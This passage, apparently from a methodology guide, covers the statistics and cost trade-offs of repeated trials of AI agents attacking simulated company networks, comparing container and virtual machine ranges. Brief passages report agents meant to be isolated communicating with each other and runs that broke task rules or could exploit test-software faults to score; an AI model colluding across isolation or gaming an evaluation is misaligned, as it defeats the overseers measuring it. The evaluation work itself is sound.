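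The formula works for repeated trials on one range, but it can be badly wrong when applied to a success rate averaged over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 88% at least once in five attempts, but the measured figure was 52.9%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and never solved others. Similarly, a model that averages 30% over ten ranges could be completing three of them every time and never completing the other seven.

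### How reliable is it?

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many trials. For success rates near 50%, estimating the rate to within 20 percentage points takes about 24 trials, and estimating it to within 10 takes about 96.

A perfect record also leaves some doubt about a model's true completion rate. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs. The exact interval for its true rate is 74% to 100%. A model with a true rate of 74% would complete five runs in a row only about 22% of the time, so the 12 completions do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely fails. Raising the bottom of the interval above 90% would take 36 completions without a failure.

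Evaluators cannot remove this uncertainty by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied between runs at temperature zero, partly because the software that runs the model does not do its arithmetic identically every time. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent's average success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, so an evaluator who uses that setting may be measuring a weaker agent.

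### Is it better than the last model?

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 6 of 10 runs, and the first completed 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which calculates a p-value from small counts, gives p = 0.37, so the counts alone are weak evidence of an improvement.

A high p-value from a few trials is not evidence that the checkpoints are equally capable. *From Controlled to the Wild*, a 2026 paper on agents for security testing, points out that realistic tests are so expensive that most have few repeats, and that a high p-value may only reflect the small sample. If two checkpoints had true success rates of 30% and 60%, ten trials of each would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 12% of the time.

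That 12% is the comparison's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Evaluators usually plan for 80%. The number of trials per model is then approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per model |
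|---|---|
| 30% and 90% | 10 |
| 30% and 80% | 15 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |

Fisher's exact test is conservative with small samples and needs about 49 trials per model to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. Even with 42 trials per model, comparing two models takes 84 trials. At eight hours per trial, that is two weeks if two copies of the range can run at once, or three days if ten can.

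Large differences take far fewer trials to detect. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one of its own. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.002.

Small samples also make comparisons of coding agents unreliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. When they compared agents using three runs of each, the worse one scored better 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences they observed would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

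#### Other ways to analyse the same counts

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison, which starts from an assumption about the success rates and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally likely at the start, 6 successes in 10 trials for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and 3 in 10 for the earlier one give a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the newer checkpoint's rate being about 13 percentage points lower to its being 60 points higher.

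A 90% probability may be enough for a government deciding whether to warn network defenders, though not for a precise claim about progress. AISI also had evidence from a second range, an industrial network called "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the first had never completed.

Software now exists for many of these calculations, but it doesn't cover every case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a package for small AI evaluations, doesn't recommend an interval for comparing two unpaired sets of results. Running ten separate trials of each of two models on one range produces unpaired results, because nothing links the first model's fourth run to the second model's fourth run.

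Comparing more models also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Five models make ten pairs, so one pair may appear different even if all five models are equally good. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a Python package for such comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

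With ten runs per model, one run can change whether a comparison falls below the usual 0.05 threshold. In the assessment of Kimi K3, that model succeeded in 1 of 10 runs and the best model in 7 of 10, which gives p = 0.02. If the best model had succeeded in 6, the result would have been p = 0.06. The 7 of 10 was also the highest of several models' results, so it probably owes something to luck.

### What the average number of steps adds

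The average number of steps completed also includes runs that fail. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best models.

Comparing models by average steps can take fewer trials than comparing their completion rates. Assuming single runs have a standard deviation of 8 steps, detecting a difference of 11.5 steps with 80% power takes about 8 runs per model, so ten runs each would be enough to distinguish Kimi K3 from the best models. Detecting a difference of 6 steps would take about 28 runs per model.

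An average also doesn't show how many runs finished. A model that always stops at step 20 has the same average as one that completes all 32 steps in half its runs and stops at step 8 in the rest, but only the second can take over the network. AISI reports that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Three of the ten Mythos runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of the lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three completed runs.

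Steps also differ in difficulty. If step 18 is much harder than those around it, many runs will end there, and a small improvement in the one skill it needs could raise the average by several steps. Publishing the last step of every run would take one line per model and let readers see where runs tend to end.

#### The shaded band in AISI's charts

In AISI's charts of these averages, a shaded band extends from the worst run to the best. As evaluators add runs, this band can only stay the same or get wider, because each new run may be the worst or best so far. Readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval for the average, which gets narrower with more runs because they make the estimate more precise.

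If a model completes 30% of its runs, the top of its band will reach step 32 in 83% of five-run campaigns and 97% of ten-run campaigns. Two models' bands can overlap almost completely even when there is strong evidence that their averages differ.

The number of runs also changes partway along some lines. In the April chart, AISI used 15 runs of Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 from there to 100 million. The band can therefore narrow and the average can shift at 10 million tokens just because ten runs have dropped out.

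### More trials or more ranges

Repeating trials on one range shows how a model performs on that range. A claim about company networks in general also depends on how much results vary between ranges, which repeated trials on a single range cannot measure. In May 2026, AISI had only two ranges and did not use them to estimate how fast AI security skills were improving. It later described comparisons based on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons based on its larger set of short tasks.

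Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two kinds of variation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Let B be the variance between ranges, meaning how much a model's true success rate differs from one range to another, and let W be the variance between trials on the same range. With R ranges and m trials on each,

variance of the average score = B/R + W/(R × m)

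Extra trials reduce only the second term, while extra ranges reduce both. For a fixed total number of trials, Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using as many tasks as possible, with few repeats of each. In their example, where B is five times W, running 100 tasks with 4 trials each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks with 40 trials each.

Their advice assumes that an extra task costs nothing to obtain. A question for a benchmark may be cheap, but a new range can take months to build. Let a be the cost of one more range and b the cost of one trial. A range with its m trials then costs a + m × b, so a fixed budget buys

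R = budget / (a + m × b)

Putting this into the formula for the variance gives

variance = (a + m × b) × (B + W/m) / budget

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them, a × B and b × W, don't depend on m. The other two are m × b × B, which rises with m, and a × W/m, which falls. Their product is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √((a/b) × (W/B))

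If a range costs as much as 100 trials and the two variances are equal, the best number of repeats is 10.

| Trials per range | Variance compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% higher |
| 5 | 4% higher |
| 10 | lowest |
| 20 | 4% higher |
| 40 | 19% higher |
| 100 | 67% higher |

The evaluator doesn't need to know the variances precisely, because anything from 5 to 20 repeats is nearly as good as 10. As a rough guide, Mustahsan and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools. The best number of repeats would be about 15 if the share were 30% and about 5 if it were 77%. Intrusion trials may vary more or less than GAIA questions.

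The cost of a range, *a*, matters more. Zero Energy's five months of labour, assumed earlier to cost $160,000, is equivalent to about 1,450 trials at $110 each. If the variances are equal, the best number of trials per range is then 38. For a range that already exists, *a* includes only the cost of setting it up and checking it. If that equals the cost of four trials, the best number falls to two. An institute with ten finished ranges and money for 20 trials should therefore run two on each if it wants a general estimate of the model's ability.

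Repeats also have diminishing returns. In Miller's example, questions vary widely in difficulty and are scored right or wrong. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

#### Counting every trial as new evidence

If the aim is to generalise to other ranges, ten trials on each of two ranges are much less useful than one trial on each of 20 ranges. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same effect with mathematics questions written from templates. Scores on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

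The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per range and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between ranges. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 trials, at 10 per range, count as 20/5.5, or about 3.6 independent trials. Earlier evaluations can be used to estimate ρ. For one coding benchmark, Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for this estimate as results from ten.

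The correction is unnecessary if the claim covers only the ranges tested. For example, if the claim is that a model completes "The Last Ones" about 60% of the time, ten trials on that range give a sample size of ten.

Evaluators comparing two models across several ranges should give both models the same ranges. They can then analyze the difference between the models on each range, so a range that is hard for both doesn't make either look worse.

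### Fewer long runs or more short ones

With a fixed number of tokens, evaluators can either give each run more tokens or make more runs. Short runs are good for measuring early steps. AISI made 15 runs of Opus 4.5 to 10 million tokens and five to 100 million. If the five long runs were among the 15, the total was at most 600 million tokens. Running all 15 to 100 million would have used up to 1.5 billion.

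The saving limits what AISI can say about how often a run would complete the range. Five runs without a completion are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 52%. The ten short runs add almost no information about that rate, because 10 million tokens were too few to finish the range.

If the aim is to see at least one completion, the choice between a few long runs and many short ones depends on how quickly the success rate rises with the token budget per run. Suppose a model completes 30% of its runs within 100 million tokens. Ten such runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one completion. Twenty runs of 50 million tokens use the same total and have a 96% chance if the model completes 15% of runs within 50 million tokens, but only a 64% chance if it completes 5%. More short runs are therefore worthwhile only if halving the budget per run cuts the success rate by no more than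 about half.

Evaluators can also start many runs and continue only some. If they choose which to continue at random, those runs give a fair estimate of the overall success rate. If they continue only the most promising runs, the success rate among them will overestimate the rate for all runs. Dividing the number of successes by the number of runs started gives a minimum, since some of the abandoned runs might have succeeded.

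### Deciding in advance when to stop

Adding trials when the results are unclear makes false findings more likely unless evaluators plan for it in advance. If they compare two equally good models after every ten trials and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference within five comparisons, using the usual normal approximation. Lowering the threshold to about 0.016 for each comparison brings that chance back to 5%.

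Evaluators can stop early when the question is whether a model can complete the range at all. They might stop at the first valid completion, or after 29 failures. A model with a 30% success rate would then need only 3.3 trials on average. They should not use the result to estimate the success rate. If a model's true rate is 10% and evaluators stop at the first completion, dividing one by the number of trials gives 26% on average. Running ten trials at once reduces the saving, because most of the tokens may be used before the first run finishes.

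The plan needs rules for which runs count. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy in 11 of 11 finished runs, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Leaving that run out gives an interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate, while counting it as a failure gives 62% to 99.8%. Leaving it out is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the fault and the evaluators had decided beforehand how to treat such cases. A replacement run would restore the planned number.

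Evaluators also need a rule for handling refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short security tasks, AISI repeated those tasks and usually needed only a few attempts. This makes sense for measuring skill, but an evaluator who wants to know how often the model would help an attacker on the first request should count the refusals.

Someone should read the transcripts of completed runs before adding them to the total. In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, only 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, but those 10 included the seven highest scores. On a range, the equivalent might be a run in which the agent obtained the flag through a fault in the test software. Evaluators should define in advance what counts as a valid completion and apply that definition equally to every model's runs.

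### Keeping the trials independent

All these calculations assume that one trial's result doesn't affect another's. Even on separate copies of the range, agents might share files, accounts or a server that stores software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. Evaluators should therefore test the isolation between copies before the campaign and check the network logs afterwards.

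If one agent passes a solution to nine others, ten completions may provide little more evidence than one. The exact interval for 10 of 10 would still be 69% to 100%, because the calculation doesn't account for how the agents succeeded.

Trials can also be correlated when the agents have no contact with each other. Ten runs on one busy server may all be slowed by the same disk, and ten runs on one afternoon may all be delayed by the model's provider. If such shared conditions account for a tenth of the variance, then under the correction used for ranges, ten trials in one batch count as about five independent trials.

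Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had each machine in their main experiment run every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine would affect them all. They could not control the hosted models, because a provider can change the software or routing behind a model's name at any time. Evaluators comparing two models can likewise run both on the same servers over the same days, mixing the trials in random order. If one model is available only later, they can run a few new trials of the older model at that time to check whether conditions have changed.

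## Choosing the size and realism of the network

Evaluators usually want to use a campaign's results to draw conclusions about networks other than the one the agents attacked, such as those of real companies. Fidelity is how closely a range behaves like those other networks. A large range with Windows computers and working defences usually has higher fidelity than a few containers, but each trial on it takes more memory and time, so the evaluator can run fewer trials.

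### What more hosts cost

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of hosts. The table assumes 4 GiB per virtual machine and uses the example server from the section on packing, which has 231 GiB free for ranges. The last column assumes that each host has a 0.5% chance of failing during a trial.

| Hosts per copy | Memory per copy | Copies that fit | Time for ten 8-hour trials | Trials that lose at least one host |
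|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 GiB | 11 | 8 hours | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40 GiB | 5 | 16 hours | 4.9% |
| 20 | 80 GiB | 2 | 40 hours | 9.5% |
| 30 | 120 GiB | 1 | 80 hours | 14% |
| 50 | 200 GiB | 1 | 80 hours | 22% |

With containers of 0.5 GiB each, nine copies of a 50-host range would fit.

Startup time depends more on the order in which hosts must start than on their number. If a range starts in three 90-second waves (the domain controller, then the other Windows computers, then the applications), it takes four and a half minutes whether the middle wave has 5 workstations or 25, as long as the disk can handle the load.

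Larger networks also lengthen the attack itself, because the agent has more hosts to examine. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RangeFactory*, using ranges of Linux containers. They built 287 attack chains, each a route through three vulnerable hosts, and placed every chain in four networks that differed only in their background hosts. The agent could see about 7 hosts in the smallest network and about 50 in the largest. They told the agents which services to attack and which known vulnerabilities those services had.

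| Model | Success with 7 hosts | Success with 50 hosts | Median time with 7 hosts | Median time with 50 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 33 min | 57 min |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 34 min | 60 min |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 36 min | 64 min |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 19 min | 35 min |

On the larger network, the success rate fell by about 10 percentage points for every model, and the median time rose by 71% to 84%. Because that network also has seven times as many hosts, a trial on it uses 12 to 13 times as many host-hours.

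Each run had a one-hour limit, and the recorded times include some overhead outside it. On the largest network, about half the runs of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro must have come close to the limit, so some may have failed only because time ran out. The limit probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since GPT-5.6 Luna's success fell by about as much with a median run time of only 35 minutes. To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator should still allow more time on larger networks.

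Jiang and colleagues calculate a 95% interval for the effect on Kimi K3 that runs from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4. This interval is very cautious because it assumes the largest variation between chains that is mathematically possible. An ordinary calculation that treats the two network sizes as separate samples of 287 chains gives a fall of about 2 to 19 points, and the other three models' intervals also exclude zero. The decline is probably real, although the chains are not fully independent because many share vulnerabilities.

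The agent's starting information affected its success much more than the size of the network did. Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges when it had only an entry address and a goal, and 55.7% when it also had the network map, the target services, their vulnerabilities and any passwords it needed. An evaluator who doubles the number of hosts but gives the agent a detailed briefing may make the test easier overall.

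### Which hosts can be simplified

Most hosts in a range are not on a planned attack route. In the eight AgentCyberRange networks, Liu and colleagues placed 43 of 156 hosts on one. The other 113 were decoys or supporting services. Removing such hosts would change the test, because choosing where to look is part of the attack. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have started by ranking the hosts.

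Evaluators can keep these hosts but reduce the memory they use by running them as containers. Suppose the 6 hosts on the route in the 20-host range stay as virtual machines, and the other 14 become containers inside one small Linux virtual machine. Each copy of the range then needs 24 GiB for the 6 virtual machines, 7 GiB for the containers and about 1 GiB for the virtual machine that runs them. The example server can hold seven copies instead of two, so ten 8-hour trials take 16 hours instead of 40.

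If the builders are unsure about four of the 14 hosts, they can leave those as virtual machines too. Each copy then needs about 46 GiB, so five copies fit instead of seven. The campaign still takes 16 hours, because ten trials need two rounds either way.

It is hard to know which hosts can be left out or simplified. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 hosts while a second agent defended it. The defender changed the Windows domain passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found one of the new administrator passwords in the records of the defender's commands, and took over the domain. A builder who had replaced the monitoring server with an empty container to save memory would have removed that route without knowing it existed.

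| Host | Can a container replace it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Idle workstation | Usually | Agents mostly scan it and move on |
| Workstation with a simulated employee | No | The employee's stored login may open a route |
| Domain controller | No | Every Windows login depends on it |
| Linux web or database server | Yes, unless the test includes attacks on the kernel | The same software runs in a container |
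| Monitoring, backup or management server | Only with its complete software and data | It holds information about other hosts |
| Firewall | Only if its rules matter and its software doesn't | A container network can enforce simple rules |

Even an idle workstation needs the expected name, open ports and entry in the company's directory to look real from outside, and a Linux container may not answer a scan the way Windows does. If an agent can recognise the imitations, it can skip them, which makes the range easier. Evaluators can check the logs of earlier trials for hosts that agents only scanned or ignored, since those are the safest to replace with imitations. This works less well for a newer model, which may explore further than older ones. On a range like Zero Energy, the builders planted no attack route, so evaluators can't assume that any host is irrelevant.

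### What evaluators have built

Happe and Cito surveyed 18 testbeds in 2025, and all but two had single computers as their targets rather than networks. The three testbeds built from containers listed 26 to 40 tasks each. Most of the nine built from virtual machines had fewer than 18 tasks, and three had only one.

The UK institute chose virtual machines partly because they can run operating systems other than Linux and allow realistic monitoring, but it also considered the layout of the network. Ghanem said that typical security challenges have few false trails and consist of a few containers on a flat network, where every container can reach every other and an agent can see the whole network with one scan. He also wanted the hosts to form a coherent whole, so that a document on one machine might describe another part of the network. Ranges that programs assemble from a stock of vulnerabilities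 tend to lack this coherence.

AgentCyberRange shows that containers can meet some of those requirements. Liu and colleagues divided each network into sections that an agent can reach only through particular hosts. Some of the ranges have antivirus software, decoy services that record any contact, or an AI agent that reacts to suspicious activity. The ranges all ran on one server with 32 processor cores and 247 GiB of memory. They don't include attacks on Windows domains, so that part of Ghanem's objection still stands.

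Liu and colleagues ran each task three times, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours. The results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 completed 32% of the tasks on average, but 44% at least once in three attempts. In one run it failed to break into a service with a standard tool, and in another it wrote its own attack program and succeeded.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also uses networks of containers, and Irregular says frontier models have already been tested on it. Its scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who can be deceived. Irregular distinguishes single tasks, sequences of steps along one route, and complete attacks with several possible routes. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training. It also doesn't publish the number of hosts or trials, so outsiders can't tell how precise the scores are.

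RangeFactory is designed mainly to produce many different ranges. It starts with 239 vulnerable applications and records what an attacker gains from breaking into each one, such as the ability to run commands. It then joins three applications into a chain if each break-in gives the attacker what the next one requires. RangeFactory accepts a range only after an AI agent with written instructions completes the whole attack. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. These consist of 287 chains, each placed in four networks, so Jiang and colleagues count them as 287 independent cases.

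This final test rejects many faulty ranges that would pass a simple health check. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 had all their hosts and services working, but the agent completed the attack on only 120. The test can also reject good ranges. Kimi K3 completed 12 of 150 ranges that DeepSeek V4-Pro had failed to complete.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied whether adding a defending agent keeps a range difficult as attackers improve. They worked mainly with virtual machines. They ran one-hour sessions on MHBench, a set of networks with 2 to 30 hosts, and sessions of 4 to 22 hours on two commercial ranges of about 15 and 20 hosts. The long sessions limited repeats, so they ran only one session with each of two defending models on each commercial range.

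At the other extreme, Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, ran attacks that took 0.02 to 0.06 seconds each. Their networks were text-file descriptions that the simulator NASim ran as a game. Language models wrote the attack scripts beforehand, and no model made decisions during a run. The paper gives a total of 6,000 runs, but its results table lists 1,000 runs for each of three scripts on each of six networks, which makes 18,000.

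| Range | Built from | Hosts | Runs per model and condition | Limit or length of a run | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Virtual machines | About 20 | 10 | 100 million tokens | Realistic systems and monitoring |
| AgentCyberRange | Containers | 15 to 23 | 3 | 2 hours | An open test that others can repeat |
| RangeFactory | Containers | About 7 to 50 | 1 on each range | 1 hour | Many different attack chains |
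| MHBench | Virtual machines | 2 to 30 | Apparently 1 | 1 hour | Effect of an active defender |
| Two commercial ranges | Virtual machines | About 15 and 20 | 1 with each defender | 4 to 22 hours | The same, on more realistic networks |
| NASim networks | Simulation only | About 5 in the published example | 1,000 on each network | Under 0.1 seconds | Speed |

The number of hosts alone is a poor measure of difficulty. MHBench's 30-host network has ten web servers with the same weakness, and ten employee computers that an attacker can reach from those servers in the same way. Opus 4.6 captured 20 of the network's 30 flags in a one-hour session with no defender. Once an agent has worked out how to attack one of ten identical hosts, it can use the same method on the rest, so the other nine add memory use and running time but little evidence about the agent's ability.

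### When more trials stop helping

Suppose evaluators measure a model's success rate on a simplified range in order to estimate its rate on a realistic one. The estimate can be wrong because of chance, which more trials reduce. It can also be wrong because the two ranges have different true success rates. That difference is the bias, and it stays the same however many trials the evaluators run. The typical size of the total error is

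error = √(bias² + variance)

For a success rate near 50%, the variance of the estimate from n trials is about 0.25/n. Ten trials on a realistic range of virtual machines, with no bias, give a typical error of √0.025 = 0.158, or 15.8 percentage points. One hundred trials on a container range with a bias of 15 percentage points give a typical error of √(0.0225 + 0.0025), also 0.158. Running 1,000 container trials lowers the error only to 0.151, and no number of trials can bring it below 0.15 because more trials don't reduce the bias.

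| Bias of the container range | Error of 100 container trials | Unbiased VM trials with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 5 points | 7.1 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 11.2 points | 20 |
| 15 points | 15.8 points | 10 |
| 20 points | 20.6 points | 6 |
| 30 points | 30.4 points | 3 |

In the simulation study by Kampakis and colleagues, the best script succeeded in 94.5% of its 6,000 runs, with a standard error of 0.3 points. But it succeeded every time on five of the networks and only 66.7% of the time on the sixth, so the standard error greatly understates the uncertainty about its success rate on a new network. The success rates also depend partly on the probability that each simulated attack works, which a person or a language model sets in the configuration files. In the published example, this probability is 80% for one of the attacks.

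Whether 100 container trials are a realistic alternative to ten on virtual machines depends on what limits the campaign. The next table uses the earlier prices for an 8-hour trial of the 20-host range, with 12 Windows hosts in the virtual machine version. The last column gives the bias at which both choices have the same error.

| What is limited | Container trials | VM trials for the same resources | Break-even bias |
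|---|---|---|---|
| Money, with Opus at $85 of tokens per run | 100 | 78 | 2.7 points |
| Server memory (ten container copies or two VM copies) | 100 | 20 | 10 points |
| Money, with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19 of tokens per run | 100 | 9 | 16 points |

Virtual machines give the better estimate with an expensive model unless the containers' bias is very small, but with a cheap model an evaluator can tolerate a bias of up to 16 points from containers. These figures exclude the cost of building the range, which favours containers if neither version exists yet.

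The calculation treats the virtual machines as unbiased, which they probably are not. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, so its success rates probably overstate what a model would achieve against a well-defended company. A container version without defenders would have the same bias, and running more trials on either version would not reduce it.

A bias does less harm when evaluators compare two models, because it cancels out if it is the same for both. AISI's results suggest that it may not always be the same. On AISI's short, single-skill tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 about as well as Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek and GLM fell further behind the closed models on the range "The Last Ones". These results show that a simpler test can overstate some models' abilities more than others', but they don't measure the bias of containers, because the short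 tasks differ from the range in much more than realism.

### Volume or realism

#### The case for volume

Ranges that can be built quickly let evaluators test many different situations. Zero Energy took five months to build, while RangeFactory needed an average of 26 minutes of machine time for each range it accepted. That figure includes time spent on rejected candidates but not on preparing the vulnerable applications. An attacker's success depends heavily on which weaknesses a network has, and a handful of ranges can't represent them all. A large set also lets evaluators compare attack stages. Using one, Jiang and colleagues found that after a successful first break-in, 24.5% to 47% of runs failed to complete the remaining two steps. Ten runs on one range would give only a rough estimate of such a rate.

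Ranges produced by one method tend to resemble each other. All of RangeFactory's chains have three hosts in a line, run Linux and depend on publicly known software vulnerabilities. Testing a model on another thousand would narrow the estimate of its performance on that kind of network, but would not show how it handles a Windows domain. The acceptance test also excludes attacks that were too hard for the agent that checked them.

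#### The case for realism

Realistic networks can be vulnerable in ways that simplified ones leave out. In the commercial company network, without a defender, Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered. It used default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, but no software vulnerabilities. A test made only of software vulnerabilities could underestimate a model that is good at finding and using such passwords.

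Defenders can change the result even more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that on MHBench, the attacker captured all 6 flags in a small network and 20 of 30 in the large one without defenders. It captured none in either network under the two most thorough defensive set-ups. A bias of 15 points seems small compared with how much an undefended range can overstate success.

Making one part of a network more realistic can introduce a new distortion if the rest doesn't match it. The successful defenders on the large MHBench network blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company couldn't protect itself that way, because its employees and customers need the servers. Adding simulated users who complain when a service stops, or a rule that services must stay available, would make a defender's success better evidence that its approach could work in a real company.

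Realistic ranges also leave little money and time for repeats, so a chance difference can be mistaken for an effect. In the commercial company network, the attacker took over 6 hosts with the defending agent present. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare this with the 11 hosts taken over in the more successful of two undefended attacks, but the other undefended attack also took over 6, partly because some workstations crashed. The defended attack took 12 hours instead of 4, which suggests that the defender slowed it down, but one session isn't enough to measure by how much. The researchers say that such varied results need statistical evaluation instead of single runs.

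Complex platforms also fail more often. On a commercial practice network that the researchers could reach only over the internet, 8 of 10 Opus 4.5 runs ended early because connections dropped or software hung.

The choice between a more realistic network and a larger number of trials depends on the model and the purpose of the trials. If the model is expensive to run and the range already exists, realism costs little extra per trial and is usually worth the money. Running more trials on simpler networks makes more sense for cheap models, for training, and for learning which kinds of weakness a model can exploit. Most evaluators have questions suited to each approach and can divide the campaign between the two.

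### A mixed design

A mixed campaign uses cheap tasks to cover many skills and expensive ranges to check whether a model can combine those skills.

1. Screen every model on many short, cheap tasks. Set the pass mark low, and also send one or two models that fall below it to the next step, to find out whether the screen misses any capable ones.
2. Run the models that pass on a few complete ranges, with enough trials to answer the question that the evaluators chose in advance.
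3. Run some of the same tasks in both a container version and a virtual machine version, with the same model, agent software and limits. The difference between the two success rates is an estimate of the bias.

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models follows the first two steps, though it ran the same models on both parts instead of using one part to select models for the other. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, or 350 attempts in total, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also gave each model ten runs on the range "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run. This split each model's maximum token budget almost equally, with 875 million for the short tasks and a billion for the range.

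Only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, which AISI defines as typical of someone with more than ten years of experience. Each model therefore made only 40 attempts at the level where the strongest models are most likely to differ. To check whether the low token limit affected its conclusions, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

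AISI's short tasks are not smaller copies of its ranges, so they can't provide the third step. When the short tasks and the ranges give different results, as they did for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cause could be a missing skill, the length of the attack or the way the tasks were built. A container version of part of "The Last Ones" would help distinguish these causes.

#### How many shared trials are needed

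Estimating the bias takes many trials because both success rates are uncertain. With ten trials of each version and success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 44 percentage points. Detecting a 15-point bias with 80% power takes about 170 trials per version, and a 30-point bias takes about 39.

Evaluators can shorten these trials by starting both versions partway through the attack. If a segment takes one hour instead of eight, two copies of the virtual machine network can complete 170 trials in three and a half days instead of four weeks. If it also uses an eighth of the tokens, the shared trials would cost about $4,200 with Opus and $610 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Opus cost is more than twice the combined cost of AISI's short tasks and ten range runs at the same prices, so an evaluator would probably measure the bias once for each version of a range and reuse the result. Since the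 bias may differ between models, a small part of the comparison is worth repeating when a much stronger model arrives.

Testing a shorter segment can hide bias that builds up over a long attack. Reading the transcripts can help even when there are too few trials to support a conclusion. If an agent in the container version repeatedly notices that a host is an imitation, the evaluators know what to repair.

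Subtracting the estimated bias from a container result is useful only for ranges or models that the evaluators tested in containers alone, and it assumes that the bias is similar there. For a model tested on the same range in both containers and virtual machines, the subtraction just reproduces the virtual machine result. If the container rate is 65% and the virtual machine rate is 50%, the estimated bias is 15 percentage points, and subtracting it gives 50% again.

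With many ranges, evaluators can test this assumption and benefit from it. Suppose they have N container ranges and choose m of them at random to rebuild with virtual machines. They take the average success rate over all N container ranges and subtract the average difference between the two versions on the m shared ones. The variance of the result is

variance = S²/N + D² × (1/m − 1/N)

S is the standard deviation of success rates across the virtual machine ranges, and D is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions. Both include chance variation from the trials.

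With 40 container ranges, ten of which also have a virtual machine version, the typical error is 6.3 points when S is 30 points and D is 15 points. The ten virtual machine ranges alone would give an error of 9.5 points, and an evaluator would need about 23 of them to reach 6.3. If D is also 30 points, the error is 9.5 points with or without the other 30 container ranges. Containers are therefore a useful supplement to virtual machines when their bias is similar across ranges, even if it is large.

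## Planning reruns for new model versions

A success rate on a range applies to one model version, run in one agent program with one token budget on one version of the range. When any of these changes, evaluators have to decide whether to run the trials again.

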